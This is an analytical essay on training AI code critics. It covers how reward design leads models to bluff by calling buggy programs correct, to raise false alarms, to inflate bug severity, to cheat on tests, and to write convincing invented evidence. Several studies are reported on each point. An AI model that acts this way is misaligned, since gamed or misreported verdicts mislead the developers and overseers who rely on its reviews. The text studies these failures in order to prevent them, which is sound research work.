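*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how badly training can go without correct programs. The researchers trained a small coding model to call short Python programs correct or buggy and, for buggy ones, to give an input that makes the program fail. Correct programs normally made up half of the training set, but the researchers left them out of one run. Before that run, the model called 80% of correct programs correct. After 30 training steps, it called 0% of them correct. It also called every buggy program buggy, so a test made up only of buggy programs would have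 given its verdicts a perfect score.

With the same rewards and the correct programs left in, the model had the opposite problem. After 100 steps it called 97% of correct programs correct but only 39% of buggy ones buggy, down from 66% before training. Including correct programs teaches a critic to report bugs less readily, but how much less also depends on the reward for each verdict. These are single runs of one small model, but the fall from 80% to 0% is too large to dismiss as noise.

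A larger experiment used models that repair programs instead of criticising them. Changing a correct program is their equivalent of reporting a hallucinated bug. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,274 buggy programs and rewarded them whenever the repaired program passed its tests. In a comparison run, they added 1,055 correct programs, about a sixth of the new total. For these, the reward also favoured changing as few lines as possible, so the best answer was to return the program unchanged.

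The researchers then gave the models 1,512 other correct programs and told them to fix the bugs. The table shows how often two sizes of model, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, left these programs unchanged and how often they repaired programs that did have bugs.

| Training | Correct programs left alone (4B) | Buggy programs repaired (4B) | Correct programs left alone (9B) | Buggy programs repaired (9B) |
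|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 30.6% | 36.5% | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| Buggy programs only | 19.3% | 55.1% | 30.7% | 63.9% |
| Buggy and correct programs | 73.7% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 61.3% |
| Buggy programs only, with PreciseCoder's reward | 48.0% | 55.3% | 51.6% | 62.5% |

Training on buggy programs alone made the models better at repairs but also more likely to "fix" working code. Adding correct programs made them less likely to do this than before training, but lowered the rate of successful repairs by 4.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. This looks worthwhile if most of the code a model will see is correct.

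PreciseCoder's own reward is also higher when a model repairs each bug without changing unnecessary lines. Models trained with this reward but without any correct programs still achieved about half of the improvement that the correct programs brought. A critic might likewise learn some restraint from a penalty for unnecessary claims about buggy programs.

The low figures were partly due to the instructions, which implied that every program had a bug. When the researchers told the models to check for bugs first and return correct code unchanged, the untrained 4B model left 68.3% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 51.4% for the version trained only on buggy programs. The new instructions helped a lot, but they didn't remove the effect of training only on buggy programs.

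Clean controls must be free of bugs, but some benchmarks have labelled faulty programs as correct. Dong examined 20 complaints that an AI auditor made about code that had passed its tests, and ran the inputs they named. For two complaints, the code's output differed from the reference solution's. For nine it didn't, and nine gave no usable input. The sample is too small to estimate how common mislabelling is, but even with a few mislabelled controls, a critic would be penalised for correctly reporting their bugs. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) lowers this risk by using 37 official fixes from real software projects as its controls. Its faulty examples include 34 official fixes with one necessary piece removed.

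### Bugs that nobody would write by accident

McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation of their work. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) shows how much this can matter. A small model trained to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable was nearly perfect on inserted bugs. On real bugs from GitHub, its precision fell by 7% and its recall by 56%. Adding a large amount of bug-free code then cut its precision to 3%.

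So the artificial bugs mainly caused the model to miss real ones, and the false alarms came mostly from testing it on realistic amounts of correct code. For anyone worried about exaggeration, including enough correct code seems more urgent than making the bugs realistic. To fix both problems, He and colleagues added a second round of training with 626 real bugs and almost 119,000 correct functions.

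Larger language models seem to transfer better from artificial bugs to real ones. CriticGPT improved on natural bugs after training largely on inserted ones. PreciseCoder's training used only single-line bugs, yet the 9B model then resolved 32.7% of the real software issues in a standard benchmark, up from 25.9% before training.

Those single-line bugs came from the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which creates them automatically and verifies them. Bottman and Oblomkov use an even simpler method. They change one operator, number or condition, and keep the change if a hidden test then fails. This produced 7,358 bugs from 726 programming problems without anyone having to write a description. But all the bugs are small local slips, so a critic trained only on them gets no practice at noticing when a program solves the wrong problem.

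Models can write more varied bugs, as McAleese and colleagues suggested, but the quality is uneven. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of model-written bugs in machine learning code from 1 to 5. Those rated 1 are open sabotage, with made-up comments to justify it, while those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to improve realism by using real bug fixes to train a model to turn corrected code back into the faulty original.

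The most natural approach is to let models make their own mistakes. *Tricky²* (2026) uses deliberate bugs instead, describing natural model errors as infeasible to collect on a large scale. But *BugPilot* (2025) collects them by asking coding agents to add features to existing software and keeping the bugs they introduce by accident. A repair model trained on these bugs did 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, with half as many examples. Accidental bugs are probably also the closest match to what a critic of AI-written code will face. However, because nobody planned them, someone has to work out what went wrong before a rater can use them.

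### What expert labels add

Experts can also label flaws directly, which lets researchers score critics outside programming. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions to questions in fields including medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Each dataset has both correct and flawed solutions, and the correct ones serve as controls. All the errors in the medical set are real model mistakes.

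Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could tell that a solution was flawed and, separately, whether they could identify the same error the expert did. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. A score based only on the verdict would have hidden this difference. It would also reward a critic that guessed "flawed" correctly and then invented a reason.

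Such a critic could be hard to catch. One of the programming tests used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program without correctly identifying its errors. The best model explained what was wrong with these arguments in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts may have scored low partly because the answers were ambiguous.

Even with a known error, it isn't always clear whether a critic has named it. When OpenAI's o3 model was given the correct and flawed solutions side by side, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics. The grader was a language model, which may have favoured some ways of describing an error over others.

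Matching seems easier in programming, where two descriptions can refer to the same bug even if they are worded very differently. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether fixing the root cause of one reported bug would also fix the other. This method had 99% precision and 98% recall when checked against matches that experts had confirmed.

Testing the scorer with false claims is also worthwhile. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, added 12 fabricated claims to the material for an automatic scorer, which rejected them all. The same study shows why a test needs many different bugs. One AI reviewer found the planted bug in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24, but each reviewer's attempts covered only eight bugs, three times each. After Kwon corrected for the repetition, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

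### A known bug with an unknown severity

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's programs calculates a term of an arithmetic progression, such as the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The automatic edit changes "n − 1" to "n − 2", so the program returns 7 instead of 9. A critic that names this bug gets full credit, whether it says the result is off by one step or says the program has a catastrophic flaw that will corrupt financial records.

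The location of the bug and the failing test are certain, but neither shows how much the bug matters, which depends on what the program is for. The person or model that inserts a bug can also rate its severity, as the generator model does in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), but that study had no independent annotators to check the ratings.

Inserted bugs might even teach a critic to exaggerate how serious flaws are. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were more severe on average than natural ones, so a critic could learn to expect serious flaws. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. Suppose that a critic often can't tell from the code how serious a flaw is, and that 70% of such flaws are serious in training but only 40% are in normal use. If the critic learned to call them all serious, it would be wrong 30% of the time in training and 60% of the time in normal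 use. Even perfectly careful raters could teach this habit, because the critic's claims would usually be true of the programs they saw. Inserting minor bugs as well, in realistic proportions, should reduce the risk.

### Real flaws that are not on the list

A program with one inserted bug may have others that nobody knows about. If a critic reports one of these, automatic scoring counts the report the same as a made-up bug. Suppose the faulty path check in the file-access function had been the inserted bug. CriticGPT's complaint that the function catches every kind of error is partly justified, but it would have counted the same as the hallucinated bug about the missing file mode.

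This problem can be severe in large programs. Paina and colleagues asked AI agents to look for bugs in 20 software projects and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. No more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of those bugs. But a panel of other models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports to be real bugs, and people who graded some of the same reports mostly agreed. A reward that treated every unmatched report as false would have been wrong about five times out of six. The short programs in CriticGPT's training data probably had far fewer unlisted bugs, though ChatGPT wrote them and nobody guaranteed that they were correct apart from the inserted bugs.

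Tools and annotators sometimes disagree about what deserves a mention. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) warns that its list of 136 issues will penalise tools whose threshold for severity differs from the annotators'. It also looks for complaints that at least three independent families of tools make but the list omits. Such agreement suggests that the list is incomplete, but tools with similar training can also make the same mistake.

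*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting how many known flaws a reviewer finds and giving no precision figure. That is sensible for a benchmark, but if the same score were used as a training reward, the critic would again face no penalty for inventing flaws. Penalizing every unmatched claim would instead train the critic not to report real flaws that nobody had listed.

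## Charging critics for confirmed false alarms

Penalising a critic only for confirmed false alarms, the claims that someone has checked and rejected, is a middle course between ignoring its unlisted claims and penalising all of them. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and on how many false alarms people recognise.

### When a warning is worth making

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues published a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and comments on proposed changes to a program. OpenAI wants it to make the comments that maximise

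P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The cost saved is the harm the bug would have done. Someone has to check every comment, right or wrong, so the checking cost always applies. The last term covers any further damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless change to working code.

Call the probability that the comment is correct p, the cost saved S, the checking cost V and the false-alarm cost F. The comment is worth making when

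pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Collecting the terms with p gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the reporting threshold is

p = (V + F) / (S + F)

If S is 10, V is 1 and F is 5, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. The reviewer should then mention any suspected bug that is more than 40% likely to be real. OpenAI published no values for S, V or F, so these numbers are only an illustration.

| Case | S | V | F | Report when p is above |
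|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
| False alarms cost only the time to check them | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| False alarms do a lot of damage | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.70 |
| The bug would be very serious | 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.11 |
| The "bug" is a nitpick | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | never |

A nitpick that takes more effort to check than it saves isn't worth mentioning, even if the critic's confidence is 100%. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. The row for very serious bugs shows how exaggerating severity can lead to false alarms. A critic that rates every bug as a disaster will report suspicions with only a one-in-eight chance of being right.

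The rule converts easily into a training reward, although OpenAI doesn't say it used the rule this way. The critic earns 0 for staying silent and S − V for reporting a real bug, and loses V + F for a false alarm. In the starting case, it earns 9 points for a real bug and loses 6 for a false alarm.

Such a reward should also correct a critic that overestimates its accuracy. Suppose the critic reports bugs to which it assigns a 60% probability, but only 30% are real. Each report then earns 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.5 points on average, so training makes such reports rarer. The reward doesn't correct alarming wording, though, unless it also depends on the severity the critic states.

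### A precise reviewer in use

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Giving the reviewer more context also improved precision. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. Once it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

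Some false alarms seem to come from too little reasoning. Even with a small reasoning budget, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs on a human-confirmed list. A larger budget mostly improved its calibration and reduced its false alarms.

Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a further change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people.

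These percentages suggest that developers found many of the comments worth acting on. They don't measure precision, because developers may postpone fixing a real bug or act on a false alarm to save time, especially when Codex helps make the change. They also don't show whether a penalty for false alarms reduced exaggeration, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a reviewer trained without the penalty.

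OpenAI tolerates more false alarms when it trains models to write code. Automated checks score the model's programs during this training, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for these checks to be over-sensitive. This fits the formula, because V is close to zero when no developer has to read the warnings, and F is small when no developer's trust is at risk. If V is 0 and F is 1, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

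But F isn't zero in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that over-optimises for its checker's approval may start to write overly cautious or stylised code. A critic like CriticGPT causes both kinds of harm, because people have to read its critiques and the grades they give are then used to train another model.

### Too large a charge teaches silence

Raising F is the obvious response to a critic that exaggerates, but an experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov suggests that the critic might then stop reporting altogether. In theory, it should drop its weaker suspicions and keep reporting the bugs it is sure of.

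They trained a small model on school maths problems, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the reporting rule with S = 1, V = 0 and F = λ, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

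With a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model declined to answer only 1% to 3% of the test problems. With 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94% of them, because its accuracy rose past the 75% it now needed. With four times the break-even penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but didn't reach it. In both runs at this level, it ended up answering "I don't know" at least 99% of the time.

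Some caution would have been reasonable at that penalty, but the model also gave up on some problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The penalty apparently made it less willing to answer in general, rather than teaching it to recognize the problems it was likely to get wrong. Once it stopped answering, it no longer earned the rewards for right answers that could have reversed the change. A critic might likewise stop reporting even obvious bugs, though a larger model may be better at telling which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

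A critic that reports no flaws can do harm, because people may read its silence as approval. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### An auditor with less and less to catch

The effect of a penalty for false alarms also depends on how often the answers are wrong, which changes if the model writing them is still in training. Agarwal and colleagues study this with a game between a solver, which writes answers, and an auditor, which plays the critic's role. In the simplest version, the auditor only chooses how often to audit and can't tell beforehand which answers are wrong. It gains S for catching a wrong answer, loses F for a false alarm, and loses V for every audit.

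If the solver is right with probability h, an audit earns on average

(1 − h)S − hF − V = S − V − h(S + F)

Auditing is therefore worthwhile only while h is below (S − V)/(S + F), which is 9/15, or 60%, with the starting numbers. This is equivalent to the reporting threshold, which requires an answer to be more than 40% likely to be wrong before it is worth challenging.

When the solver is right more than 60% of the time, training teaches the auditor to stop auditing, so the solver faces no penalty for wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a persuasive wrong answer earns the solver some extra reward, as it can in training on human approval. The solver's errors therefore return until training favors auditing again. The two models can cycle around a balance point at which the solver is right exactly 60% of the time.

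A higher penalty for the solver lowers the rate of auditing needed to keep the solver at the balance point, but doesn't move the point itself. A higher charge for false alarms lowers the balance point. If F rises from 5 to 20, the point falls from 60% to 30%, so a charge meant to make the critic more truthful could make the answers worse.

The real effect is probably smaller. A useful critic can tell some wrong answers from right ones, and it keeps earning rewards for catching obvious errors even when most answers are right. The balance point is also unstable, so the models may never settle there. Agarwal and colleagues note that in laboratory versions of such games, people did inspect less when punishments were higher, but offenders also responded to punishments more than the theory predicts.

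Agarwal and colleagues then tried the game with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained, and the auditor wrote one test to expose a bug or abstained. When the rewards were fixed, with 1 point for a catch and −1 for a false alarm, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time about halfway through training.

The researchers' explanation is that correct programs had become common, leaving too little to catch. This can't fully explain the result, because 59.8% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still incorrect programs at the end. The other rewards probably mattered too. The auditor lost 2 points whenever its test was invalid and nothing when it stayed silent about a faulty program, so silence was safer for a model that wasn't very good at writing tests.

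In another run, an automatic controller switched between eight sets of rewards during training. Incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's outputs, partly because the solver learned to abstain on problems it would probably have got wrong. By the end, the controller rated all eight sets about equally, so the result supports changing the rewards as the models learn but doesn't show how large the penalty for false alarms should be. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each method only once.

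### Paying too much for real bugs

A company could raise the reward for catching real flaws instead of the penalty for false alarms, which would give the critic less reason to stay silent. But Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments show that raising this reward can produce false alarms even when false alarms are never rewarded.

The models again judged short Python programs, half of them correct. The verdict "correct" earned b points, and nobody checked it. The verdict "buggy" earned r points if the model also gave a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and nothing otherwise. In their experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov use p for the share of a model's counterexamples that worked before this training, so it no longer means the chance that a comment is correct.

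When a program is buggy, the model can say "correct" and earn b for certain, or say "buggy" and earn pr on average. If pr/b is above 1, reporting the bug earns more reward on average. If it is below 1, the model earns more by calling the buggy program correct, which the researchers call bluffing. They deliberately didn't run hidden tests that could have exposed the bluffs, so that each buggy program could represent one whose bug the tests miss.

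They tried different ratios with two code models, four versions of a logic puzzle and the maths problems. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which for code means judging at least 80% of the buggy programs to be correct. The table shows the code models' results on programs they hadn't seen in training.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy (Qwen coder) | Correct programs called correct (Qwen coder) | Buggy programs called buggy (Phi) | Correct programs called correct (Phi) |
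|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 0.95, both models almost entirely stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 3, they reported most bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. If 10 of every 100 programs were faulty, the Qwen model trained at a ratio of 3 would flag about 9 of the faulty ones and about 50 of the 90 correct ones.

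No input makes a correct program fail in this setup, so a false alarm always earned 0, and the model missed out on the b points it would have received for saying "correct". The rewards on the other half of the programs, the incorrect ones, caused the false alarms.

The researchers set b at 0.3. At a ratio of 3, pr is 0.9, so calling a buggy program "buggy" earns 0.6 more on average than calling it "correct". Calling a correct program "correct" earns 0.3 more than calling it "buggy". A model that could tell the two kinds of program apart would learn to give the right verdict on each. But Bottman and Oblomkov measured how training on some buggy programs would shift the models' verdicts on others, and found that it moved the verdict on correct programs about 90% to 100% as much as on other buggy ones. Training mostly changed how readily the models said "buggy" about any program, and it made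 them readier to say it because the reward difference was larger on buggy programs than on correct ones.

The same arithmetic roughly explains the other rows. At a ratio of 2, pr is 0.6, so the push and the pull are both 0.3 and nearly cancel. At 1.25, the push is only 0.075. Both models trained at that ratio almost stopped reporting bugs at first, then began to recover once they had settled on the right verdict for most correct programs. From the measured values, the researchers estimate that false alarms start to spread at a ratio of about 2.2.

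A stricter checker can't solve this, because the checker already rejects every false alarm. Adding more clean controls to the training set would help, and so would raising b, up to the point where bluffing becomes worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend keeping the ratio comfortably above 1 but below the point where false alarms spread, and measuring p on the model in question.

The damage may be partly temporary. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the Qwen model called correct fell to 13% early in training, then rose to 45%, and longer training might have raised it further. The researchers trained only small code models and ran each setting once, so the exact tipping point will probably differ for other critics.

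There are signs of the same effect elsewhere. The repair models that Zhan and colleagues trained only on buggy programs became more likely to change working code. Bottman and Oblomkov also mention a model trained to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements. After that training, it called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

Checking the claims matters as much as the average reward. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, as often as the starting model would have earned the reward. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts dipped and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68% to 85%. It ended at 1% or less in all four lottery runs. The checker rewarded only valid proofs, so the models got better at writing them until honesty earned more than bluffing. Under the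 lottery, better proofs earned nothing extra. An approval reward resembles the lottery to the extent that raters accept claims without checking them.

The collapsed puzzle models still contained the information needed to tell the cases apart. The researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activity before the training. After the training, it could still rank the two puzzles in a pair, one of each kind, correctly at least 92% of the time. A critic that stops reporting bugs may therefore still be able to detect them.

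These results suggest starting with a generous reward for proven catches and cutting it once the critic has improved. This worked on the logic puzzles. At a ratio where the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% in three ordinary runs, it never dropped below 67% in three runs that began with a generous phase. Nobody has tried this on the code task, where a generous phase above 2.2 would probably start by teaching the critic to raise false alarms.

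### False alarms that nobody recognises

Bottman and Oblomkov's checker runs the program, so it catches every false alarm. A person checking critiques in ordinary use will miss some false alarms, and the critic then gets the same reward as it would for finding a real bug.

Return to the reward of 9 points for a real bug and −6 for a false alarm, and let a be the chance that the person recognises an invented bug. On average, inventing one earns

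9(1 − a) − 6a = 9 − 15a

This is positive whenever a is below 0.6. As in the toy model of exaggeration, the charge therefore removes the obvious false alarms and leaves the convincing ones, which are the most likely to mislead someone.

Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that training made their models' invented evidence more convincing. Their reward did not penalize confirmed false claims. Such a penalty would presumably have reduced the effect without removing it.

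People also reject true claims. Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced software engineers to assess the reviewer's comments, and even they struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said she had at first thought some of Codex's comments on her own code were wrong, then discovered after an hour of digging that Codex was right.

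If people wrongly reject a true claim with probability w, it earns 9 − 15w on average. The difference between what true and false claims earn is then

(9 − 15w) − (9 − 15a) = 15(a − w)

If people reject 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, a true claim earns the critic 10.5 more points on average than a false one. For an obscure claim about how a library behaves, people might reject 30% either way, and then a true claim earns no more than a false one. Raising the charge widens the 15-point difference between an accepted claim and a rejected one, but it can't help when people reject true and false claims equally often. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar result for a solver whose judge makes mistakes. The deterrent against wrong answers weakens as the judge's rejection rates for wrong and right answers get closer.

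### What random expert audits cost

One reply to this objection is to have experts re-examine a random sample of the claims, with as much time as they need. Agarwal and colleagues propose a related scheme for the solver and auditor. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of those it doesn't. The random share is drawn after both models have committed to their responses, and neither model knows the result. The auditor can then lose reward for staying silent about a wrong answer.

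To catch convincing false alarms, experts have to audit claims that ordinary raters have already accepted. If they audit only a few, the fine has to be large. Suppose raters always accept a convincing false alarm, which then earns the critic 9 points, and experts recognise 90% of the ones they audit. The table shows the fine that would just cancel the average gain, and the audit time needed for 10,000 accepted claims if each audit takes an hour.

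| Share of accepted claims audited | Fine for a false alarm found by an expert | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 41 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 191 | 500 |

Large fines also hurt honest critics, because experts make mistakes. If experts wrongly reject 5% of true claims, a true claim loses half a point on average in every row of the table, which seems tolerable. If they recognise only 60% of false claims and wrongly reject 30% of true ones, the fine has to rise further, and a true claim loses 4.5 points on average, half its reward.

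At low audit rates, this loss becomes an occasional very large penalty, which makes the training signal erratic. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from models that cheat on tests. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks where the routine test was easy to fool and a stronger check took too many resources to use every time. On one task, scaling up the penalty to make up for unaudited cases reduced cheating, but it left the models 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained with a smaller penalty and better-chosen audits.

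On programming problems, random audits failed to stop the cheating. Starting with the problems where the fewest attempts had passed the quick test nearly eliminated it, with the same penalty and about half as many checks. The training method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so a single successful cheat among many failures gets the biggest boost. For a critic, this might mean first auditing accepted claims where raters rejected most of its other critiques of the same program.

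Li and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable and that its mistakes don't depend on what the model does. Running a full set of tests comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but expert judgment may not. If training penalises the critic only for false alarms that experts recognise, it still rewards the ones they miss. Auditing more claims doesn't fix this, because the experts would accept those false alarms too.

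## Scoring the stated severity and asking for proof

Penalizing a critic only for false alarms wouldn't stop it from exaggerating, even if the experts never made a mistake. A trivial flaw that the critic calls critical is still a real flaw, so the report isn't a false alarm. CriticGPT's complaint that the file-access function catches every kind of error would have earned full credit despite its alarmist warning about "security risks", because the function does catch every kind of error.

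Inflated severity can also bring back false alarms if the reward uses the critic's own estimate of S, the loss that catching a bug would prevent. With the earlier penalties of 1 for checking and 5 for a false alarm, raising S from 10 to 50 lowers the reporting threshold from 0.40 to about 0.11.

Take a suspected bug that has a 20% chance of being real. If the critic puts S at 10, reporting the bug earns 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 6 = −3 points on average, so the critic does better by saying nothing. If it puts S at 50, the same report earns 0.2 × 49 − 0.8 × 6 = 5 points on average. Raising the penalty for false alarms is a poor remedy. To bring the threshold for reporting the inflated claim back to 0.40, the penalty would have to rise from 5 to about 32, and an honest critic that put S at 10 would then have to be nearly 80% sure before reporting a bug.

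A better remedy is to take S from the reference severity. Overstatement then neither raises nor lowers the critic's reward, so the severity the critic states needs its own score.

### Scoring rules for severity

It is tempting to make the critic bet on its own words, so that a more serious claim earns more if the flaw is real and loses more if it isn't. Let s be the severity the critic states, from 1 to 10, and p the chance that the flaw is real. If the critic earns a points per unit of severity for a real flaw and loses b points per unit for a false one, its average reward is

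pas − (1 − p)bs = s[pa − (1 − p)b]

The part in brackets doesn't contain s, and the formula doesn't include how serious the flaw really is. When p is above b/(a + b), the part in brackets is positive and every extra unit of stated severity raises the expected reward, so the critic does best by claiming 10; when the part in brackets is negative, it does best by staying silent. With a = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is two-thirds. A critic that is 80% sure of a typo earns 0.4 points on average if it rates the typo 1 and 4 points if it rates it 10.

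Making the penalty grow faster than the reward doesn't help. Suppose a critic that states severity s earns s if the flaw is real and loses s²/20 if it is false. If the critic thinks the flaw is real with probability p, it maximizes its expected score by stating 10p/(1 − p), up to the maximum of 10. That is 2.5 for a flaw it considers 20% likely and 10 for any flaw it considers at least 50% likely. The stated severity now depends on the critic's confidence that the flaw is real, but still not on how severe the flaw is.

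To get honest ratings, the rule has to compare the stated severity with the reference severity, r. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap, (s − r)². Its average value is

(s − expected r)² + variance of r

The critic controls only the first term, which is zero when s equals the expected severity. Suppose a flaw's severity is 10 if strangers can reach the function and 1 if only its owner can. With a 30% chance of the first and a 70% chance of the second, the best report is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7.

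| Stated severity | Penalty if the flaw is a 10 | Penalty if the flaw is a 1 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0 | 24.3 |
| 3.7 | 39.7 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 81 | 56.7 |

Even the best report has an average penalty of 17 here, because the critic can't determine which case it is in. If there is no penalty for staying silent, the critic will avoid reporting flaws like this one unless the reward for a confirmed flaw is large enough to offset the penalty.

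The answer 3.7 is also hard to interpret. Anything up to 3.9 counts as low on the CVSS scale, so a busy maintainer might ignore a flaw that has almost a one-in-three chance of being a disaster. The critic's answer would be more useful if it gave a probability for each severity level, which a squared penalty can also score, and stated what the severity depends on. If the critic writes "Critical if strangers can call this function, otherwise minor", the maintainer knows what to check.

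The best report depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the gap itself rather than its square, the best report is the median severity, which is 1 in this example. If each point of underrating is then penalised three times as heavily as a point of overrating, the best report rises to 10, with an average penalty of 6.3 compared with 8.1 for reporting 1. A security team that fears missed disasters might reasonably choose such a rule, but the rule would reward the critic for overstating severity.

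Hallucinated bugs need separate treatment. If they count as severity 0, a possible disaster of severity 10 with a 40% chance of being real gets an expected severity of 4, the same as a moderate flaw that certainly exists. To avoid mixing seriousness with certainty, severity should be scored only on confirmed flaws, and the penalty for false alarms should account for doubts about whether a flaw exists.

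### A benchmark that weights bugs by severity

Some researchers already use severity when they score code reviewers. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 150 code changes, 100 with automatically inserted bugs and 50 from real bug fixes. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and a version that weights critical findings by 4, high-severity ones by 2, medium ones by 1 and low ones by 0.5.

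The weights change which model scores higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ordinary F1 (0.365 to 0.343) but lost on weighted F1 (0.485 to 0.543). Sonnet found fewer of the bugs, but a larger share of its reports were right.

Both the models and the answer key rate the severity of each flaw, and Kumar and colleagues don't specify whose rating sets the weight. For real flaws, the answer key's rating is safer because the critic can't change its reward by relabelling a bug. It then earns eight times as much for finding a critical bug as for finding a low-severity one. But a false alarm isn't in the answer key, so its weight has to be either a fixed number or based on the critic's own rating.

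If the critic set all the weights, it could raise its score without finding anything new, and the severity label would again become a measure of confidence. Suppose it reports four flaws, two of them real, so its precision is 50%. It is fairly sure of the real ones and doubtful about the others. If it labels the first two critical and the other two low, the real flaws weigh 8 in total and the false ones 1, so its weighted precision is 8/9, or 89%.

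Weighting flaws by the answer key's severities works only if those severities are sensible. Here a program generated the labels for the inserted bugs and extracted the labels for the real bugs from their fixes. No person had validated the labels for the real bugs. This weighting also doesn't test the critic's own severity ratings, so a critic that called every flaw critical would get the same score as one that rated them accurately.

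### Where the reference severity comes from

A reference rating is most useful when the rater hasn't seen the critic's. Suppose a flaw deserves a 3 and the critic rates it 7. The squared penalty should be 16. But if the critic's rating influences the rater to choose 5, the gap shrinks to 2 and the penalty to 4. If the reward for finding the flaw also depends on the rater's number, the exaggeration increases that reward too.

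Anthropic records Claude's severity rating before any outside review, so the security firms that check its findings can't influence that rating. Claude's rating could still influence a firm that sees it before doing its own review.

Some evidence suggests that official scorers don't rate independently. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores in NVD, the US government's database, with those from the organisations that register flaws, which include software makers, researchers and companies that run bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). The scores differed for 61% of the 43,997 flaws that had both. In the main estimate, the odds of disagreement were about eight times as high when the other organisation scored first as when NVD did, though the effect was much weaker for software makers and researchers. One explanation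 is that organisations sometimes copy a score that NVD has already published.

Anthropic's six outside firms reproduce each flaw before they rate it, but they may not know how people use the software, and maintainers usually do. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes two cases where this mattered. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal, a program that runs long sequences of tasks, as critical because an attacker could take control of other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because the attacker would need a privileged internal credential and could reach only tasks they already knew about. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical. An outside firm called it high and MinIO called it medium, because the attack allows only reading and requires a token that already gives full control of the storage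 cluster.

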